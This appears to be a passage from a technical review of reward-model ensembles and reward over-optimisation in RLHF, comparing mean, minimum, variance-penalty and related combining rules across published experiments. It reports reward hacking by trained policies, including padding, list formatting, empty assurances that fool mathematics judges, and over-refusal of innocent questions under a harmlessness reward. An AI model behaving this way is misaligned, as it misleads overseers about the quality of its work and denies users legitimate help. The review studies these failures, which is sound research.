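The formula relies heavily on its assumption about tails, as Afrin and Shihab acknowledge. Suppose the only error is a shared flaw that adds 20 points to one response in 10,000. The variance of this error is 0.04, so the formula would limit the overstatement to 0.86 when n is 10,000. But a flawed response turns up in 63% of such searches and wins each time, so the average overstatement is about 12.6. A low variance estimated from ordinary responses therefore doesn't rule out a large overstatement caused by rare ones.

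### The case for averaging more models

The theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues from the first section seems to contradict all this, since the gap left by averaging k reward models shrinks like 1/√k. Their proof first shows that the true reward lost by optimising a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. It then shows that averaging k models reduces the mean-square error from σ² for a single model to σ²/k.

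The second step needs the models to be independent draws whose average is the true reward. Under those conditions the products of different models' errors average to zero, and only the k squared terms remain. If the models share an average error b instead, the mean-square error of the ensemble is

mean of b² + σ²/k

and a larger ensemble approaches the best policy for the true reward plus b. So the two theories agree on the mathematics. Afrin and Shihab allow a shared error and find that it survives averaging, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume there is none. They say so openly and leave systematic bias to future work.

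It is hard to see how the draws in an ordinary ensemble could be both independent and right on average. The paper gives different training runs as an example of independent draws. If the runs use the same preference data, they are independent given those data, but their average is whatever the data and architecture tend to produce. If we treat the data as random too, it is more believable that the average is right, but the runs are no longer independent because they share the data. Separate data from separate annotators would help, though a bias common to all annotators would remain. The paper's example of helpful answers and refusals is another likely source of shared error. When the data do not determine the reward gap between two groups of responses, something else about the training must, and that may be the same in every run.

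Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees little for ensembles of realistic size. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the constant is about 5 billion. The paper offers an alternative constant, but it is even larger for long responses. With standard deviations of 0.5 for the true reward and for each model's error, the ensemble needs more than 10^17 members before the bound falls below 2, which the gap can never exceed anyway. Real ensembles may converge much faster, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

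### Trying to measure shared error

Whether b is zero has to be measured, and Afrin and Shihab's audits show how hard that is. They used five reward models from three families and treated the scores of a sixth, from another family, as the true quality. Two small language models each generated 32 responses per prompt, and Afrin and Shihab used the ensemble to pick the best. The table compares a single reward model with an ensemble of four on 200 test prompts.

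| | First language model, 1 → 4 reward models | Second language model, 1 → 4 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean's error | 1.80 → 1.09 | 2.07 → 1.28 |
| Overstatement of the chosen response | 1.19 → 0.80 | 1.27 → 0.69 |
| Quality lost against the best response | 1.80 → 1.62 | 1.72 → 1.45 |

The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Overstatement fell by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality fell by only 10% and 16%. These are comparisons between particular models, so some of the difference may come from which models were added rather than how many.

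The figure of 1.5 may not be strong evidence of shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that random mistakes in the stand-in for true quality show up as an error common to every model measured against it. If the four models' errors were completely independent and the stand-in were exactly as noisy as each model, half of every measured error would come from the stand-in. The four models would then seem to be worth only 1.6 independent models, which is close to the audit's figure.

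They propose using two stand-ins whose mistakes are independent and comparing the errors measured against each. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy stand-in gave estimates as high as 1.63, while a pair gave 0.62 at every noise level. Finding two suitable stand-ins for real tasks is harder. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Since the two models tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders, at least one of them is badly wrong about those answers.

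This difficulty does not arise when answers can be checked. In a second audit, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems in the test set. At least one answer was correct for only 44 of the problems. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Choosing by the minimum gave 13, as did penalising disagreement and weighting the models by their error covariance. A method that tries to model the hidden common factor gave 11. The choice among these rules made no detectable difference. The single reward model that had done best on separate data gave 9. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all the possible single models.

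Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the mathematics data into a guarantee, using a variance limit estimated from 80 pairs of answers. In all 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes, the guarantee was no better than the limit already set by the scoring scale. The typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs, even on this task, where a computer can mark the answers.

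Collecting human labels only where the reward models disagree would save effort and help to settle those disagreements, but annotators would never see the responses that all the models overrate. In a small trial by Afrin and Shihab, choosing training prompts by disagreement instead of at random changed the final score by 0.023 (interval −0.023 to 0.069), so three training runs were too few to show whether it helped or hurt.

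Other work suggests that shared errors are common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading language models from different companies when they act as judges. At that correlation, any number of these judges would be worth at most 2.4 independent ones. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions.

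### How optimisation makes a plausible set out of date

Suppose developers overcome all this and draw up a sound plausible set before training. It may not stay sound. The toy case from the first section had two common responses and a rare, odd one, which a flawed reward model overrated. We can work out how often that model correctly ranks two different responses drawn from the current policy:

| β | Pairs ranked correctly | Average true quality |
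|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 92% | 0.743 |
| 0.04 | 30% | 0.861 |
| 0.005 | almost 0% | 0.555 |

Before optimisation, a model with 92% accuracy would pass any reasonable test. By the time β reaches 0.04, true quality has risen but accuracy has collapsed, because the comparisons that remain after optimisation are the ones the model gets wrong. Even though the reward model has not changed, a set chosen using the first row could not be justified using the second.

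*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can remain wrong for a new policy even with unlimited data from the reference policy. A reward model usually cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in its data. A policy that produces different responses needs a different compromise.

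*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a real example, in which policies were trained on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies began refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training scored these refusals positively, while another harmlessness model, kept out of training, scored them negatively. The problem did not occur on a data set of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. A harmlessness model can thus be reasonable for one set of prompts and responses and unreasonable for another.

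Developers could update the set as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to do this without new labels. They weight each old comparison by the ratio of the current policy's probability of producing its two responses to the original policy's probability. They then retrain the reward model with these weights, continue optimising the policy, and repeat. On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method.

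The weighting may account for only part of the improvement. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Extreme weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights heavily. At their main setting, a comparison whose responses had become a billion times less likely kept 98% of its weight. The retrained reward models therefore learned from almost the same mixture of data as the original one.

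Without the flattening, old data would soon be insufficient. A policy that is D nats from the reference policy can concentrate on responses that the reference policy produces only about once in e^D samples, and a data set much smaller than e^D may contain none of them. This fits the scaling law in Aouad and colleagues, in which performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons support about 9 nats of optimisation, and twice as many nats would require 100 million comparisons.

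Afrin and Shihab's limit on overstatement has the same problem. They extend it to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given the search's full history. They note that repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the models overrate. To keep a plausible set current, developers would need new evidence about the policy's responses, such as human labels, each time the policy changed.

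## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Nobody appears to have tested Bickel's rule on reward models. A search of preprints in December 2026 found Bickel's paper but no experiment that combines reward models this way. Researchers have tested the most similar rules: the mean score, the pointwise minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Most of these tests use a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did.

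### Penalising disagreement

The variance-penalised score of a response is

mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the price of disagreement. Coste and colleagues, who call this uncertainty-weighted optimisation, included it as a less severe alternative to the minimum.

The penalty limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting one reward model. Suppose k models agree on a response, and then one of them starts to overrate it by g points. The mean rises by g/k, but the variance rises from zero to g²(k − 1)/k². The combined score therefore changes by

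g/k − λg²(k − 1)/k²

which is never more than 1/(4λ(k − 1)). With five models and λ = 0.5, the policy can gain at most 0.125 points, and it loses if the model overrates the response by more than 2.5 points. Under the mean, its gain has no upper limit. If all five models overrate the response equally, the variance stays at zero and the penalty does nothing.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the three rules in a theoretical analysis. They imagine an opponent who reweights the models for each response to lower its average score, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The result is

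−β log [(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−rₖ/β)) / k]

A very large β keeps the opponent from changing the weights, so the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

With only a few models, the approximation can be poor. If two models score a response 6 and 0, with β = 1 and so λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives 0.69, but the variance-penalised score is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is lower than either model's score. Hahami and colleagues also point out that five models give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71%.

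Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, which would set λ at 1/(2β), though they say the two values of β need not match. Coste and colleagues' experiments do not fit this suggestion well. Their main KL penalty was 0.01, which implies a λ of 50, but they used a λ of 0.5 in most runs. With a λ of 50, if two models' scores differed by more than 0.04 points, the penalised score would be lower than both.

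Like the minimum, the variance penalty depends on the free constants in the scores, so developers must make the scores comparable before using it.

### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues compared all three rules in 2023. Their policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

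Five proxy reward models shared the same training labels and differed only in random seed. Most had 44 million parameters, though some experiments used proxies with 7 million or 1.3 billion. Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. An n of 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. The PPO runs usually lasted 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n without label noise, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With label noise, the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean over-optimised, unlike the minimum and the variance penalty.

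These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. A rise from 1.0 to 1.3 is 30%, but adding 1 to every gold score would make the same rise 15%. Win rates do not have this problem. For 25% label noise, the table shows how often the ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than one obtained with a single reward model.

| Method and size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty |
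|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The improvement of about 75% thus corresponds to a win rate of only 58%. The minimum did about as well as the variance penalty, with win rates of 58.3% for best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models and 57.9% for PPO with the smallest ones. In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using an ensemble at all, and the mean was at most 3.6 points behind the variance penalty. In PPO, the mean was 7 to 8 points behind, and with the smallest reward models it hardly beat a single model. This is probably because best-of-n can only choose among responses the reference policy generates, while PPO can keep moving towards responses that one ensemble member overrates.

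Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced over-optimisation in PPO but did not remove it. With a penalty of 0.01, they prevented it and lost almost no gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. In theory, a penalty of 0.01 barely restrains the policy, because at the exact optimum a one-point error in the reward would multiply a response's odds by e^100. The policies must therefore have been far from that optimum when training ended. Still, when Coste and colleagues extended the runs to 10,000 steps, the ensembles stayed close to their best gold scores.

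Disagreement within the ensemble suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Exploiting only errors shared by all the models would not be expected to increase the variance, so at least some of the errors the policy exploited under the mean must have been specific to individual models.

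Using four or five reward models worked noticeably better than using three, but there was little difference between four and five. The results also held with 35% label noise and with most reasonable values of λ. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did, so excluding models from the plausible set based on validation loss would have removed the wrong one.

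### Later simulations

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tried a design that needs less computation, in which three scoring layers, or heads, share one underlying network. They scored each response by the lowest of the three heads and compared this with taking the minimum over three separate reward models. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Ordinary PPO led to over-optimisation, while both ensembles largely avoided it and reached similar gold scores. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for the separate models.

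Ahmed and colleagues did not run PPO with the mean, and in their design the mean would add little. Each head is linear, so it multiplies the network's features F(y) by a list of weights hᵢ. For any fixed weights wᵢ,

w₁h₁·F(y) + … + wₖhₖ·F(y) = (w₁h₁ + … + wₖhₖ)·F(y)

Averaging the heads' scores can cancel some of the randomness in training, but the result is still a score that a single head could have produced. The same is true of Bickel's rule if it applies fixed weights to the scores. Taking the minimum is different because the minimum can come from a different head for each response.

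Heads can disagree even if nothing else differs. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten heads on a frozen network, with only about 2,000 adjustable parameters each, and the variance of their scores still ranged from 3 to 14. Fitting a linear head to frozen features is a convex problem, so the heads cannot end up in separate local optima. The spread must come from stopping before the best fit or from directions that the data do not determine. It does not measure errors in the features, which all the heads share.

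Cautious rules did less well in a larger simulation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of four reward models with up to 2.7 billion parameters each. Its five baselines, most of which still over-optimised, included the minimum and the variance penalty, but not the mean. Since the KL penalty was a separate baseline, the closest comparison is with Coste and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, where the cautious rules also did not fully prevent over-optimisation.

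Dai and colleagues' explanation is that several ensemble members overrate the same unfamiliar responses. They didn't measure this in the ensembles, but they showed that a reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar responses. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that a model of the reward training data classed as impossible at that point. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses and 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, and avoided over-optimisation at all three reward model sizes.

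Fu and Xue (2026) report a comparison in *UMM-RM* that goes against the 2023 ranking. They propose training a reward model with several parallel blocks, called experts, and then merging the blocks into one network. They used PPO to train policies against the merged model and against ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the policies' answers. The table shows the merged model's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, so a lower number means a stronger ensemble.

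| Ensemble rule | Against the merged model with 4 active experts | Against the merged model with 6 active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.3 | 4.4 |
| Variance penalty | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Minimum | 17.4 | 16.8 |

The mean did best and the minimum worst. This comparison is indirect, since the three ensembles' policies never faced one another, and most answers were ties. Fu and Xue also trained on human preferences without adding label noise, which was what made the mean over-optimise in best-of-n in 2023. Their single reward model ranked 44.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, while the mean of four ranked 55.0% correctly. Averaging over seeds alone is unlikely to explain this difference, so the single model and the ensembles may have differed in other ways.

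Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept retraining the reward models on new labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) combines reward models trained on data from successive rounds, so its ensemble members differ in more than their seeds. It concludes that there is "no free lunch" in merging them. With 160 million parameters per reward model, an ordinary ensemble and a worst-case one came close to a single model trained on all the data, but only by the fourth round. With 70 million parameters, they did considerably worse. If the old data are still available, it seems better to pool them than to combine the models.

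### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model is itself a learned model, and a higher gold score evidently does not guarantee that an answer is true. Coste and colleagues describe the sample answers from policies trained with ensembles as strong, and these are less repetitive than the answers from policies trained with single reward models. But when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained with the variance penalty placed Seattle-Tacoma International Airport about 70 miles east of the city and said travellers could get there by ferry. The airport is south of the city and much closer.

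Reward models are also less likely to share errors in the simulations than in practice. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random weakens every preference but favours no particular kind of response. Human annotators can consistently favour one kind, such as long or flattering answers, and every reward model trained on their choices may learn to do the same. Fu and Xue's gold model learned from the same human preferences as the proxies, so it may not detect a bias that they all learned from them.

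The choice of ensemble members has the opposite effect. The 2023 models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, so they probably shared more errors than a more varied ensemble would. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even ensembles with different pretraining seeds do not eliminate over-optimisation.

Coste and colleagues also chose λ and each method's KL penalty using the final gold score. With noisy labels, this gave the mean a KL penalty of 0.1 and the other methods 0.01. Developers without access to the true reward can't tune their settings this way. This matters less for λ, since most values worked, and the minimum has no λ to tune. Even the 7-billion-parameter policy is small by the standards of 2026, and none of these simulations shows whether the ranking of the rules holds for much larger models.

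### Implications for a near-equal average of extremes

No experiment has tested Bickel's rule, so we can only infer how it would perform. One version of the rule treats each reward model as certain about the true reward and reduces to the ensemble mean, so the results for the mean apply to it directly. The mean usually beats a single reward model, but it can over-optimise if the labels are noisy, and in PPO it may need a stronger KL penalty than the cautious rules.

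The version that combines predicted preferences uses only the highest and lowest predictions, with weights between 37% and 63%. We can compare it with the other rules most easily by applying the same idea to scores, with equal weights. Suppose five models would all score a response correctly except for an error of 5 points. The table shows how far this error moves each rule's combined score when λ = 0.5.

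| Rule | One model overrates | One model underrates | All five overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.0 | −1.0 | +5.0 |
| Average of extremes | +2.5 | −2.5 | +5.0 |
| Variance penalty | −1.0 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| Minimum | 0 | −5.0 | +5.0 |

The average of extremes rewards exploiting a single model two and a half times as much as the mean does. If the mean over-optimises because the policy exploits individual models, as the growing disagreement in 2023 suggests, the average of extremes should over-optimise sooner. Averaging the extremes of probabilities instead of scores would limit the damage, but so would taking the mean of the probabilities.

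For ordinary errors, the harm from relying on the extremes depends on how the errors are distributed. Afrin and Shihab simulated their model of shared and individual errors, drawing the true quality and both kinds of error from normal distributions. They ran 50,000 simulated prompts for each of 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and number of responses. The overstatement of the chosen response's quality never exceeded 56% of its theoretical limit, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its own, so the limits held but were loose.

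They tested only the mean, but in their set-up no other rule can do better. With normally distributed errors, the differences between the models' scores are independent of both the true quality and the mean score, so a rule that uses those differences adds noise but no information. With five models whose independent errors each have a variance of 1, the error variance is 0.20 for the mean and 0.26 for the average of the highest and lowest scores. With ten models, the figures are 0.10 and 0.19. If the models share half of their error variance, the figures for five models are 0.60 and 0.63, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

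The average of extremes is more accurate than the mean if the errors are spread evenly between fixed limits. With five models, its error variance is then 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the mean. The extremes are informative in this case because no error can go beyond the limits. Optimisation tends to produce the opposite situation, in which one model's error on an unusual response is far larger than its errors on ordinary ones.

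In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. This is analogous to combining a sound reward with an exploitable one. Correctness was the real aim, so one of the two rewards was exactly right, much as Bickel's rule assumes that one of the plausible methods is right. With the summed reward, a 4-billion-parameter model gave at least one correct answer in four attempts on 22% of problems. The share was 58% when the model earned the brevity reward only for correct answers.

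They also prove, for a simplified version of training, that the easier reward wins under any rule that treats the two equally and gives some credit for satisfying only one. This applies to an equal average but not to the minimum, which gives no credit unless both rewards are satisfied. In their experiments, reducing the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse. The result does not carry over directly to an ensemble, because brevity is a separate goal rather than a second estimate of correctness. But it suggests that keeping a sound reward model's weight above 37% would not be enough if another model in the ensemble is much easier to satisfy.

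Testing Bickel's rule directly in best-of-n would take little compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each prompt, but testing another rule for combining the scores requires no new responses. Anyone with the individual scores from such an experiment could apply Bickel's rule to them, comparing each response with a fixed reference response, and see whether the gold score falls sooner than it does under the mean.

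## Experiments with human preferences and checkable answers

In most of these simulations, a learned model both labelled the training data and judged the final results. Other researchers have trained reward models on human judgements, or used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In their experiments, combining several graders has often helped but has not reliably stopped over-optimisation. The choice of graders has tended to matter more than the rule for combining them.

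### The Google experiments

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research published a large comparison on human data in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human comparisons, and those for news summaries on labelled examples of whether one text follows from another. These labels also fix the zero point of the news models' scores.

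The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each of the five had a different random seed, which also determined the sample of web text it saw. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. Each ensemble contained five of these reward models, either one from each pretraining run or all five from the same run, differing only in the fine-tuning seed.

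The team scored the results with two models outside the ensembles. One was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. It ranked 79.5% of held-out Reddit summary pairs correctly, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter reward models, but on assistant replies it was only about two percentage points more accurate. Because this model might share the reward models' errors, the team also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data.

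In the best-of-n test on Reddit posts, each reward model or ensemble chose one of 64 summaries. The table shows how often the T5 grader scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy.

| Rule | Different pretraining, 3 billion | Same pretraining, 3 billion | Different pretraining, 220 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 73.1% |
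| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 72.7% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 68.5% |

Changing from shared to different pretraining added 2.7 points when the large reward models were combined by their mean. For any one ensemble, the best and worst combining rules were at most 1.7 points apart. The minimum beat the mean only slightly, and only with the smallest models. On assistant replies, the mean had the highest win rate for every size and type of ensemble. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models on both tasks.

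The median ignores the extreme scores, while Bickel's rule for two outcomes uses only those. The median should have beaten the mean if single members had often made huge errors, but it did slightly worse, so such errors were probably uncommon among 64 samples. They may matter more under heavier search, because best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the reference policy, while Coste and colleagues' largest searches reached about 8.4.

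The reward models also scored the summaries that other reward models chose. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21 points. Scores from models that shared its pretraining run rose 89% as much, and scores from models with other pretraining runs rose 76% as much. Comparing models with different pretraining therefore reveals about twice as much overrating as comparing models that differ only in fine-tuning, but it cannot reveal errors common to every run.

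### Reinforcement learning on human preferences

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much farther. The next table shows the T5 grader's average score for assistant replies after training with the smallest reward models. A smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
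| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every ensemble over-optimised when β fell from 0.05 to 0.025. Varying the reward models' pretraining limited the damage far more than subtracting the standard deviation did. In the ensemble with different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation did much worse than taking the mean, the reverse of what Coste and colleagues found with PPO. Chance may explain part of that gap, since each setting needs its own training run. Eisenstein and colleagues give no reinforcement learning figures for the minimum, which they describe as generally inferior to the other rules.

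Larger reward models did better. When the reward models had 3 billion parameters, the T5 grader's score for every ensemble was still rising at the weakest penalty, 0.01, whereas the score for single reward models had begun to fall. But win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as policies moved farther from their starting point, showing more over-optimisation than the T5 scores did. The T5 grader, which was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, had evidently missed some of the damage.

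### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that the ensemble had failed to prevent. This ensemble averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining. On each task, they compared the policy trained on the ensemble with policies trained on its individual members.

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data had this format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
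- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Annotators had favoured slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to the lengths that training produced.
- News summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

The news result may also explain why ensembles helped so little on that task. The team suggests that writing less was an easy way to score well on all the reward models at once.

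No weighting of these members could have removed a bonus that they all gave. Suppose a feature such as list formatting adds bᵢ points to model i's score without improving the reply. With non-negative weights that sum to one, the combined bonus is

w₁b₁ + … + wₖbₖ ≥ the smallest bᵢ

The pointwise minimum also rises by at least the smallest bᵢ. Bickel's rule for predicted preferences has the same limitation. If every model gives the formatted reply more than a 50% chance of winning, the lowest and highest predictions are both above 50%, and so is any average of them.

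Weighting the five members differently could still have reduced the lists, because two of them apparently rewarded lists less. But developers would have had to know that lists were the problem and which members to favour, and Bickel's weights do not provide that information.

Disagreement between the models is a weak sign of such exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. Their standard deviation grows with length, but so does their mean. For every ten extra words, the mean minus the standard deviation still gains 0.86 points and the minimum gains 0.8, both without limit. Subtracting half the variance from the mean instead would stop the growth,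 but only after 500 extra words.

The evidence that these changes were harmful is less direct than the evidence that they occurred. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the outputs with the preference data but did not collect new human ratings, and some users may like lists. It is easier to call a summary a failure if it leaves out the numbers in a news story than to call a response a failure because it uses a list.

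### Evaluators for mathematics answers

Mathematics problems leave little doubt about what counts as success. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on school mathematics problems. An evaluator model received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". They used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

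When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of rewarding correct answers directly. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. By then, the solutions were full of empty assurances that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model in training and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had found solution templates that most of the evaluators accepted, even though the evaluators came from different developers.

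Averaging log-probabilities is logarithmic pooling without the rescaling, so one evaluator's low probability can sharply reduce the combined score. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the geometric average is 0.31, while the plain average is 0.75 and Bickel's rule gives 0.50. The collapse therefore occurred under a rule that is more cautious than Bickel's in such disputes. But the experiment tested only one ensemble and one rule, and one of the four evaluators was the policy itself. It doesn't show whether using the minimum, or four independent evaluators, would have delayed the collapse.

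Giving the evaluator a few true answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-evaluation but showed the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which increases the reward by about 0.1. If an evaluator shown the true answer gives the same wrong solution a probability of 0.001, the solution scores about 6.9 points less than a correct one. If this happens on one problem in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by 0.07, which offsets most of the gain.

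Single judges from several model families can also fail on such problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against one judge at a time, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges accepted more answers in every combination where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points. Over 150 steps, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

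One accepted solution was correct until its last line, where it wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. If fluent reasoning with one wrong step misleads judges from every family, combining them will not help much. Better judges did help. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%.

### Error correlation across model families

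An ensemble drawn from several developers should share fewer errors than one whose members differ only in their seeds, but recent measurements suggest the benefit is limited. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

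Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers often make some wrong options tempting. Comparing pairs of models is more useful. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed only 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers on one leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the other. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even across developers. Using graders from different companies may therefore add little independence, and choosing the best model from each may add even less.

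Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They also had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. Even before optimisation begins, a policy that resembles its judges may therefore make errors that they overlook.

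Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven families. On 1,000 preference pairs, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes the panel equivalent to about two independent judges. On three tasks that asked how one text relates to another, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while ten human annotators were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges on the main task, the two judges came from different families.

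The average correlation between models' errors, even when measured accurately, does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. They could also never all be wrong together, with either none or exactly two wrong on each question.

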